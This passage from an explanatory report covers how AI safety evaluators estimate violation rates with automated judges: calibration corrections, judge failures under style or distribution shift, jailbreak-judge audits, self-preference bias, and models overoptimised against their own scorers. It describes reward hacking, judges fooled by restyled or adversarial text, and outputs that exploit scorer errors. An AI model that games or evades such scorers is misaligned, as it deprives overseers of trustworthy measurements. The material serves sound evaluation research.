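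Suppose people label a calibration set of 1,000 random outputs and find 8 violations, or 0.8%. The scorer flags 3.0% of these outputs but only 2.44% of the test set, which suggests that the calibration set has more violations than usual by chance. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.8% + (2.44% − 3.0%) = 0.24%. But setting λ = 1 treats every extra flag as an extra violation, and only 18% of flagged outputs are violations. With λ = 0.18, the estimate is 0.8% + 0.18 × (2.44% − 3.0%) = 0.70%.

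*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, for any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the scorer is biased. The scorer's errors affect both scorer means in the same way, so they cancel on average. A good choice of λ also guarantees that the variance is no higher than with human labels alone. If the scorer is useless, λ should be zero, which makes the estimate the human mean. Estimating λ from a small calibration set can weaken both guarantees somewhat.

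Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the scorer is perfect. With the best λ, no method that uses the same verdicts and labels can have a lower variance in large samples. Using the best λ is equivalent to estimating the share of flagged outputs that are violations and the share of unflagged outputs that are violations, then applying those shares to the flagged and unflagged outputs in the whole test set.

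The table shows 95% margins of error for our scorer, in percentage points, calculated with their variance formulas. We assume that people label 10,000 random outputs and that the test set is so large that its sampling error doesn't matter.

| Method | True rate 0.5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.14 | ±0.78 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.31 | ±0.41 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±0.28 | ±0.37 |
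| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±0.13 | ±0.36 |

When the violation rate is 20%, people would need almost five times as many labels to get the same precision without the scorer. When the rate is 0.5%, the same scorer saves only about a sixth of the labels, and two of the three methods do worse than ignoring it. The best λ is 0.89 at 20% and 0.18 at 0.5%.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using two language models as judges and human labels for a random tenth of each dataset, or about 41 to 49 labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, making them nearly useless. They were 0.35 to 0.44 wide for λ = 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and two equivalent methods. A simple interval from the human labels alone would have been about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added little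 or nothing. This is unsurprising because their J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human labels. If the true violation rate is 0.5% and raters wrongly call 0.5% of compliant outputs violations, the rate in the human labels will be about 1%, and prediction-powered inference will reproduce that rate. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disputes.

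### When violations are more common in the calibration set

Because violations are rare, a company might build a calibration set of 500 violations and 500 compliant outputs from old tests. This works for the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the set only to estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity. If those are the same on the calibration set as on the test set, the correction still gives 0.5% on average.

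Prediction-powered inference gives badly wrong estimates with this set. The human mean is 50%, and the scorer flags 46% of the set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 50% + 2.44% − 46% = 6.44%, almost 13 times the true rate. With λ = 0.18, it is about 42%, because the estimate stays close to the human mean, which doesn't reflect the test set's rate. If the company had drawn the labelled outputs from the test outputs with known chances of selection, it could have removed this bias by weighting them as Pinterest does.

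Lee and colleagues claim that their method is robust to distribution shift between the calibration set and the test set. In their simulation, they fixed the share of correct answers at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while prediction-powered inference became biased. But the simulated judge had the same error rates on both sets, and Rogan-Gladen depends on that assumption.

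### When two models share a calibration set

Labelling outputs from one model and reusing the scorer's error rates for the next saves a round of labelling, but the error rates may differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this reuse on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The test compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and supposed that an evaluator had human labels only for Qwen. A judge model, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

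On biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The judge rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right answer through poor reasoning. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Method | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
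| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction favours the wrong model by 33 points, and its interval is far from zero. This is worse than the comparison from the raw verdicts, because the correction counts the judge's extra rejections of Gemma's answers as violations by Gemma. Separate calibration removes the false confidence, but its interval is too wide to be useful because J is near zero. PPI++ favours the right model but exaggerates the difference, and its interval also excludes the true value.

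Fiedler also derives the size of the error. With violations as positive, and the old model's error rates applied to the new model:

bias in the new model's rate = [ r × (change in Se) − (1 − r) × (change in Sp) ] / J of the old model

Each change is the new model's value minus the old one's, and r is the new model's true rate. When violations are rare, the second term matters far more. Suppose two models both have a violation rate of 0.5%, and our scorer has a specificity of 98% on the old model's outputs but 97.5% on the new one's. If we correct the new model's rate using the scorer's error rates on the old model's outputs, we get 1.07%, more than twice the old model's rate. Labeling more of the old model's outputs can't fix this, because the example already assumes we know those error rates exactly.

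Switching to prediction-powered inference doesn't help if the labels still come from only one model. Fiedler proves that the method is then unbiased only if λ = 1/J and both models have the same error rates, in which case it is identical to Rogan-Gladen. With the company's calibration set of 500 violations and 500 compliant outputs, for example, λ = 1/0.88 gives an estimate of 50% − 1.136 × 43.56%, or 0.5%.

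Lee and colleagues' result and Fiedler's are compatible. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the share of violations to differ between the calibration and test sets, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must stay the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break this condition, and suggest estimating error rates within groups, such as short and long responses. Even with the same judge and instructions, the condition can hold when the same model faces harder prompts but fail when a new model writes in a different style.

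### Equal accuracy is not enough

A scorer that is equally accurate on two models can still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the scorer is correct on 80% of each system's outputs, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. These numbers imply the following error rates.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | J | Expected flagged share |
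|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 84% | 80% | 0.6 | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.6 | 60% |

The judge misses more of A's violations and wrongly flags more of B's compliant outputs. Correcting B's rate with A's error rates gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.6, or 73%. This widens the apparent gap between the two equally safe systems from 14 points to 23.

J is also the same for both systems, so the difference in J, which Fiedler recommends reporting as a warning sign for shared calibration, would be exactly zero here. He says a small difference is not enough to show that sharing is safe, and recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity too. The warning sign can also be inconclusive in practice. On his maths questions, the interval for the difference in J under Mistral Large included zero, but shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6) when it was actually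 0.3 points ahead.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case from tests with adversarial prompts. An earlier study found that Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, had an unusual way of responding safely, which two different judges often mistook for harmful behaviour. Such mistakes were rare for other models. A ranking based on those judges would have made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

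Developers face this problem whenever they compare a new version of a model with the previous one. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the error in such a comparison into two parts. Let D be the true difference between the versions and δ the difference in flagged shares that comes only from changes in the scorer's error rates. Then:

- difference in flagged shares = J × D + δ
- difference after correcting with the old version's error rates = D + δ / J

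The scorer shrinks the true difference, and the correction restores it but also magnifies δ. Suppose J is 0.5 and δ is 2 points. If the true difference is 20 points, the raw verdicts give 12 points and the corrected ones give 24, which is closer. If the true difference is 2 points, the raw verdicts give 3 and the corrected ones give 6, so the correction makes the estimate worse. Successive versions are often close in quality, so the second case may be more common.

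Li tested this on coding agents, using 20 pairs of versions and 250 real software issues. Three language models judged whether each agent's code fixed the issue, and the software's own tests provided the reference verdicts. Reusing the old version's calibration raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of this increase may come from noise in the estimated error rates, which dividing by J also magnifies, rather than from changes in the judges' behaviour. In 8 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's verdicts alone indicated a clear improvement that the software tests could not establish.

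Evaluators can instead run a paired audit, getting reference verdicts for both versions on the same random tasks and adjusting the results with the judge's verdicts. With 80 audited tasks, the judge made the interval only 5% narrower, about the same gain as auditing nine more tasks. Judges may help less with comparisons than with single rates because two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. That leaves fewer real differences for the judge to detect, while its errors on the two versions may be largely unrelated.

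### What to label when violations are rare

When violations are rare, it is often better to have people read the flagged outputs than to estimate the scorer's specificity. In the worked case, the scorer would flag about 2,440 of 100,000 outputs. If people read all of them and confirm 450 violations, they remove the false flags and establish that at least 0.45% of the 100,000 outputs are violations. Dividing by a sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 0.5%. If the sensitivity is actually between 84% and 96%, the estimate ranges from 0.47% to 0.54%. By comparison, the Rogan-Gladen interval with 3,100 calibration labels ran from 0% to about 1.1%.

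This method depends on the scorer's sensitivity instead. If the scorer caught only half of the violations, the true rate would be 0.9%, and reading the flagged outputs wouldn't reveal this. To find missed violations, people also have to read a random sample of unflagged outputs, as in the earlier stratified sampling example. Reading the flagged outputs also doesn't fully correct comparisons between models. For systems A and B, it would reduce the measured rates to 38% and 45%, which still differ because the judge misses more of A's violations.

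Evaluators who want to share calibration between models can check whether the scorer's error rates are the same on both, but they need labels for both models to do so. To estimate the difference between two specificities of about 98% to within half a point, they would need about 6,000 labelled compliant outputs from each model. If those labels came from random samples of each model's outputs, evaluators could use them directly to estimate a violation rate of 0.5% to within about 0.2 points, without correcting for the scorer's errors.

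## When do validated scorers fail on new kinds of output?

Evaluators check a scorer on one set of outputs and then use it on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the two sets, such as a new model, writing style or language. An early sign that it matters came in 2020, when Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgements with scores from Perspective API, which was trained on comments written by people. They agreed with the scorer on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs.

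With samples this small, chance alone could produce an eight-point gap. The correlation between their judgements and the scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65. Chance is less likely to explain this drop, but a narrower range of toxicity among the GPT-2 outputs could partly explain it.

### An audit of four judges

In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported a much larger check, which tested judges on the outputs that models produce under adversarial prompting, where researchers rely on judges heavily. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests unaltered and also applied four attack methods. The judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

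People rated the outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and outputs rated 3 or higher count as harmful in the audit. Of the 6,642 outputs, the researchers rated 2,370, and workers on Labelbox, a data-labelling service, rated the other 4,272 after passing a short quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

For the accuracy test, the researchers selected 2,746 outputs so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the requests were unaltered, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper concludes that judges do only slightly better than chance.

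A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain these results. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant output, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. A perfect scorer has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. With an AUROC this low, moving the threshold mostly trades missed violations for false flags.

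### Which outputs people labelled

These accuracies were measured only on outputs under attack that a fifth scorer, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The researchers had people label only those outputs to save time. Most attack attempts end in a plain refusal, which is easy to classify, and this filter removed nearly all of those refusals.

According to the counts in the paper, people rated 1,437 of the flagged outputs as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of the outputs in the labelled set. The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts fit its report of fewer outputs at each higher level of harm.

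A judge can be close to random on hard cases and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs. StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are violations, and the other 9,000 are plain refusals. A second judge classifies every refusal correctly, but only 55% of the flagged violations and 55% of the flagged compliant outputs. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but it flags 121 violations and 351 compliant outputs, so about three quarters of its flags are false. The audit found a serious problem with what judges flag under attack, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are close to random in general.

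The audit also can't show how many violations the judges miss overall, because human raters never saw violations that StrongREJECT didn't flag. Some of the measured errors may come from the definition of harm. Raters assessed whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. A judge that looks for usable instructions would be marked wrong on those responses even if it read them correctly.

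### Success rates after scaling by precision

To estimate how far false flags inflate attack success rates, the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision on that attack. An attack with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 20% would drop to 18%, below one with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60%, which would drop to 30%. In the case the audit highlights, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after scaling. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and uses a judge to pick the output most likely to be harmful. With so many attempts, the judge may pick the output whose harmfulness it most overestimates.

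However, scaling by precision corrects for false flags but not for missed violations. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), a company preprint, compared a dedicated safety classifier with three general chat models on outputs that people had labelled. The classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a sensitivity of 97.4%. The chat models had precisions of 81% to 94%, but sensitivities of only 6% to 65%.

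If 100 outputs were violations, the classifier would flag about 117 outputs and the least sensitive chat model about 7. Multiplying each count by that judge's precision would give 97 and 6. The first is close to the true count, but the second is still far too low. Gao recommends reporting both precision and sensitivity, which would at least alert readers to the chat model's low sensitivity.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

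Evaluators without human labels might run several judges and trust the verdicts on which they agree. To test this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* defines a measure of agreement, where p is the share of judges that flag an output:

concordance = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 if they are unanimous, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

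Agreement among judges is good evidence of correctness only if they make mistakes for different reasons. If their errors were independent, a judge would be about as accurate on outputs that all the others got wrong as on any other outputs. But three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall and only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the others got wrong. The judges may be reacting to the same cues. For example, a reply that uses the vocabulary of a dangerous subject without providing any help could mislead all of them.

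The selection of outputs probably makes agreement among judges look less useful than it is. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless output in the set, so similar judges were likely to misjudge them too. In an ordinary sample, where most outputs are easy to judge, unanimous judges would be right more often.

The researchers also propose a smaller test set of 41 requests on which the judges' average accuracy reached 70%. Because they picked the requests by the judges' accuracy on them, some of this gain would probably disappear with new outputs. A violation rate on these requests also provides no evidence about requests whose outputs are hard to judge, where a model could behave worse.

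### The same content in another style

The outputs in the audit differed in many ways at once. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style. They took 100 outputs with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Humans labeled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time. The table gives the share of violations that each judge missed.

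| Judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful outputs in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless outputs when they were stories (14%, down from 22%), so the style made it more lenient overall. WildGuard's increase was five outputs, which could be chance. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter with stories, wrongly flagging 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12% in their original form.

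Errors of this size can distort comparisons between equally safe models, as in the earlier example of systems A and B. If half of each model's outputs were violations, the HarmBench classifier would flag 55% of the outputs from a model that writes in the original style and 39% of those from one that tells stories.

The same classifier was right on 83% of the original outputs in this study, compared with 45% and 58% in the audit. Half the outputs in each test set were harmful, but the audit included only outputs that another scorer had flagged. A judge's published accuracy can therefore depend as much on how researchers chose the outputs as on the judge itself.

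Eiras and colleagues also found that text added to mislead a judge could make some judges miss every violation. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges in *Style Over Substance*. They found that changing the framing of a reply barely affected most of the judges but did affect a few, and that a different grading prompt removed most of the effect in one of those.

### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

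Style can also influence scorers that compare answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines how reward models and language models that choose the better of two answers respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. A correlation between length and score wouldn't show whether length itself affects the score, because a long answer may also be more complete. The paper therefore uses counterfactual pairs, in which two answers to the same question differ mainly in one feature.

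To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged every pair.

The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Favouring a feature isn't always an error. For example, the models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people tended to like lists too, so the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, their choices conflicted with the majority in more than half of pairs. The three language models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

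Human votes are noisy, so the 39.4% reflects that noise as well as the models' errors. If each person had a 60% chance of preferring the plainer answer in every pair, a majority of three would prefer it in 65% of pairs. A model that always chose the plainer answer would then conflict with the majority 35% of the time. The flattery result is stronger evidence of a fault because it shows a consistent preference that people as a group don't share.

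The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of the comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from such data to favor lists for their own sake. On the counterfactual pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Further training on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse reduced the conflict rate only to 32.5%.

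These results cover how judges choose between answers and don't measure how well they identify violations. A judge that tends to choose flattering answers might still identify flattery correctly when asked about it directly. An evaluator with a rule against flattery would have to test separately whether it does.

### When the scorer itself changes

A scorer can also change while the outputs stay the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data with Perspective API in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The text was the same as in 2020, but Google had retrained the classifier, and the number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676.

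Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored stored outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models that had been running for about six months. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic). The organisers had scored each model when they added it, so they had used different versions of the scorer for different models.

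Mixing versions can mislead readers even within one study. If researchers keep the 2020 labels for the prompts but score new outputs with a later version, the "toxic" group contains about 10,000 prompts that the later version scores as non-toxic. The models then look less toxic than they do when one version scores both prompts and outputs. The rescoring doesn't show which version is closer to human judgement. The newer one may well be better, but even an improvement makes old and new results incomparable.

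Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the API, will shut it down after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). After that, nobody will be able to use the API to rescore old outputs or check published results, such as the 0.50 rate at which GPT-3 produced at least one flagged output in 25. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (*Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the API. They have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare other scorers with it on those texts.

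Hartmann and colleagues also dispute Gehman and colleagues' interpretation of a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. On such a dataset, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, and the toxic and harmless ones otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the odds for the same score fall to 9 × (1/99), a probability of about 8%.

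### Dialect, language and length

Perspective's errors also varied by dialect and language. According to studies that Hartmann and colleagues review, it flagged text in African-American English too often and scored German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, a model that used this insult equally often in both languages would have looked toxic only in English.

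Jigsaw did not publish who labelled the training data or what those people believed, so outsiders could measure such differences but not trace their causes. The labellers, their instructions or the choice of texts could each have caused them.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. The 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts fit within this limit, but an insult at the end of a page-long answer would not have changed the score. A model could therefore have appeared less toxic only because its insults came later.

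These findings all concern one classifier, and current judges may do better. But a judge's results on English text are still weak evidence about its error rates in Hindi, so evaluators need labels in each language and dialect their users write in.

### Judges that favour their own family

When a developer uses its own model as a judge, the judge may also be more lenient with models like itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Among outputs that had failed a criterion, the paper compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

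On a test of instruction-following, 11 of 12 judges wrongly passed their own outputs more often than other models', but the difference was statistically clear for only two. Some differences were far larger on code, where GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. A model that overlooks a special case when writing a program may overlook it again when checking it, so this may not be favouritism. Either way, the missed failures make the model's own results look better. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the effect on the instruction-following test but didn't remove it.

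Evaluators can easily mistake the quality of a model's answers for favouritism by the judge. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models chose between answers from those families, but never judged their own outputs. Qwen's answers won most often and Yi's least often, whichever model was judging. A difference in quality, rather than bias in the Qwen judge alone, could therefore explain why the Qwen judge chose Qwen's answers much more often than others, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's.

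The researchers therefore compared how different judges scored the same model family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. In both cases, the family's own judge gave it 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. Across the four families, this gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

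It is less clear how much this affects safety verdicts. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, found no strong sign that judges reported lower failure rates for their own model family than for others. This is weak evidence against bias, because the comparison has the same flaw as the first one for Qwen and Yi. If a judge's own family really does fail more often than others, that difference can hide the judge's bias towards it.

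Hiding the models' names may not reduce bias much, perhaps because the text itself contributes to it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they didn't know who had made them. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges could predict the wording of their own family's answers more easily. Accounting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused it.

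### Checks before reusing a scorer

Evaluators who reuse a scorer need fresh human labels for every new model and for each condition that could change the outputs, such as a new language, a new kind of attack or much longer replies. Fifty labelled violations can be enough to detect a large drop in sensitivity. If a scorer with a supposed sensitivity of 90% catches only 35 of the 50, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 55% to 82%, which excludes 90%. Detecting smaller changes takes more labels.

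If 50 violations are hard to find, evaluators can rewrite known violations in the new model's style and have people confirm that they are still violations. These rewrites test the scorer only on differences the evaluators thought of, so they can't fully replace labels on the model's own outputs.

Evaluators should save the outputs and record the scorer's exact version, its instructions, the threshold and the date, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in the scorer. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that public comparisons rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the organisers should rescore all the earlier models too. Evaluators can keep the old version of a scorer if they can download its weights. A company that hosts a scorer may replace it without changing its name, as Hartmann and colleagues warn about OpenAI's moderation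 service.

A fixed version of a scorer can miss slurs and coded expressions that appear after its training. When evaluators switch to a newer version, they can run both on the same outputs for a while to measure how much of a change in the flagged share comes from the switch. They can also have people label the outputs that only one version flags, to see which version is more accurate on those outputs.

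Some of the labels should go to outputs that the scorer left unflagged, since labelling only flagged outputs would make even the least sensitive judge in Gao's comparison look reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes labelling unflagged outputs as too inefficient because most of them are plain refusals. A second scorer of a different kind can make the search more efficient by showing which unflagged outputs to sample more heavily.

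## What happens when a model is optimised against the scorer that measures it?

Developers often use the same scorer to train a model or choose among its outputs, and then to report how well the result respects the preference. The reported gain then includes both real improvement and gains from exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are violations, and the scorer flags 90% of them and no compliant outputs. Suppose also that training against this scorer removes 95% of the violations it flags and none of those it misses. The flagged share then falls from 1.8% to 0.09%, a twentieth of its original value, while the true violation rate falls from 2% to 0.29%, about a seventh of its original value.

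Correcting the flagged share with error rates from before the training would still understate the true rate. The scorer's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 31%, because most of the remaining violations are of the kind it misses. Dividing the flagged share by the old sensitivity gives 0.1%, about a third of the true rate. This can happen even if the model has no information about the scorer, because training reinforces whatever gets a good score.

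Korbak and colleagues measured the drop in toxicity with Detoxify, the same classifier they used in training, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Text that Detoxify wrongly scored as harmless was marked "good", and the model learned to imitate it. But much of the drop is probably real, because conditional training doesn't search for outputs with unusually good scores and so has less opportunity to exploit the classifier than the methods described below. Comparisons between methods that all trained on Detoxify's scores are more reliable than the comparison with standard pretraining, though one method could still exploit the classifier more than another.

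The style checker has no errors to exploit if the preference is that code passes pycodestyle, because the checker then defines what a violation is. A model could pass by writing trivial programs, but those programs would contain no violations, and a separate test of usefulness would reveal the problem. With a toxicity classifier, by contrast, training can exploit any gap between the classifier's predictions and people's reactions.

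### Picking the best of 100 outputs

Choosing outputs by their score has the same effect as training against the scorer. Suppose a higher score is better, and each output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is 2.51 on average. The score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41, and the best of 100 scores is 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so each supplies half of the 3.55, and the chosen output has an average quality of 1.77. A random output has an average quality of 0, so selection does improve quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

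Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of zero is:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Under this formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so choosing from more outputs never makes the result worse on average. It can make the result worse if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The highest-scoring output may then be an ordinary one with a huge error. As a simplified example, suppose the scorer is perfect except that one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score, and that every output with the phrase has a quality of 0.

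| Outputs to choose from | Bell-curve error: score | Quality | Rare large error: score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The scorer with the rare error is the better of the two when there are 100 outputs to choose from, but it is useless with 10,000, because at least one output almost always contains the phrase and scores highest. A check on 100 random outputs would miss the phrase about 90% of the time.

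In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for training. When the scorer's error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score without being any better than the model it started from, even under a common penalty for moving away from that model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result is more a warning about scorers that developers might use in future than a finding about existing ones.

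### Toxicity scores after strong detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic scores with human verdicts after strong optimisation. They combined three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing training documents that Perspective API scored as even slightly toxic, steering the model away from toxic text as it wrote, and using a separate classifier to reject toxic drafts. For the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the share that produced at least one continuation scored as toxic in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 1%.

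The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations for each setting. The average human toxicity rating fell along with the Perspective score, so the methods made the model less toxic. But people disagreed with the highest scores more often after detoxification. With the strongest methods, most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. These groups were small, and only three samples remained in the highest band when all three methods were combined.

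Precision falls when violations become rarer, so a larger share of false positives doesn't prove that the model exploited the classifier. Signs of exploitation would be toxic text that gets low scores and harmless text that the model has stopped writing because the classifier gives it high scores.

Welbl and colleagues found signs of the second. Perspective tended to flag harmless text that mentioned minority groups. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% in the original model to 30.2% after the strictest filtering of the training data. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The filter had also removed many documents that mentioned such groups, so the model had less opportunity to learn how people write about them.

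The researchers measured this side effect with the model's loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Filtering increased the loss more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, so the smaller training set may explain some of the overall increase, but it doesn't readily explain why the loss rose more for some groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also found that detoxified models wrote worse text after prompts in African-American English.

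The scorer also exaggerated a difference between dialects. After filtering, it rated at least one of 25 outputs as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference, giving average toxicity scores of 0.02 (standard error 0.03) and 0.04 (standard error 0.04), respectively.

### The overoptimisation curves

Collecting human labels at every stage of optimisation would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" scorer instead, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller scorer and tracked how its gold score changed.

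They used two kinds of optimisation. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, as in the example with 100. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, in many small steps that make high-scoring outputs more likely. To measure how far each had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence:

KL = E[ log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) ) ], with y drawn from the new model

If every output that the new model produces is ten times as likely as it was under the old one, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score changed as follows:

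- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

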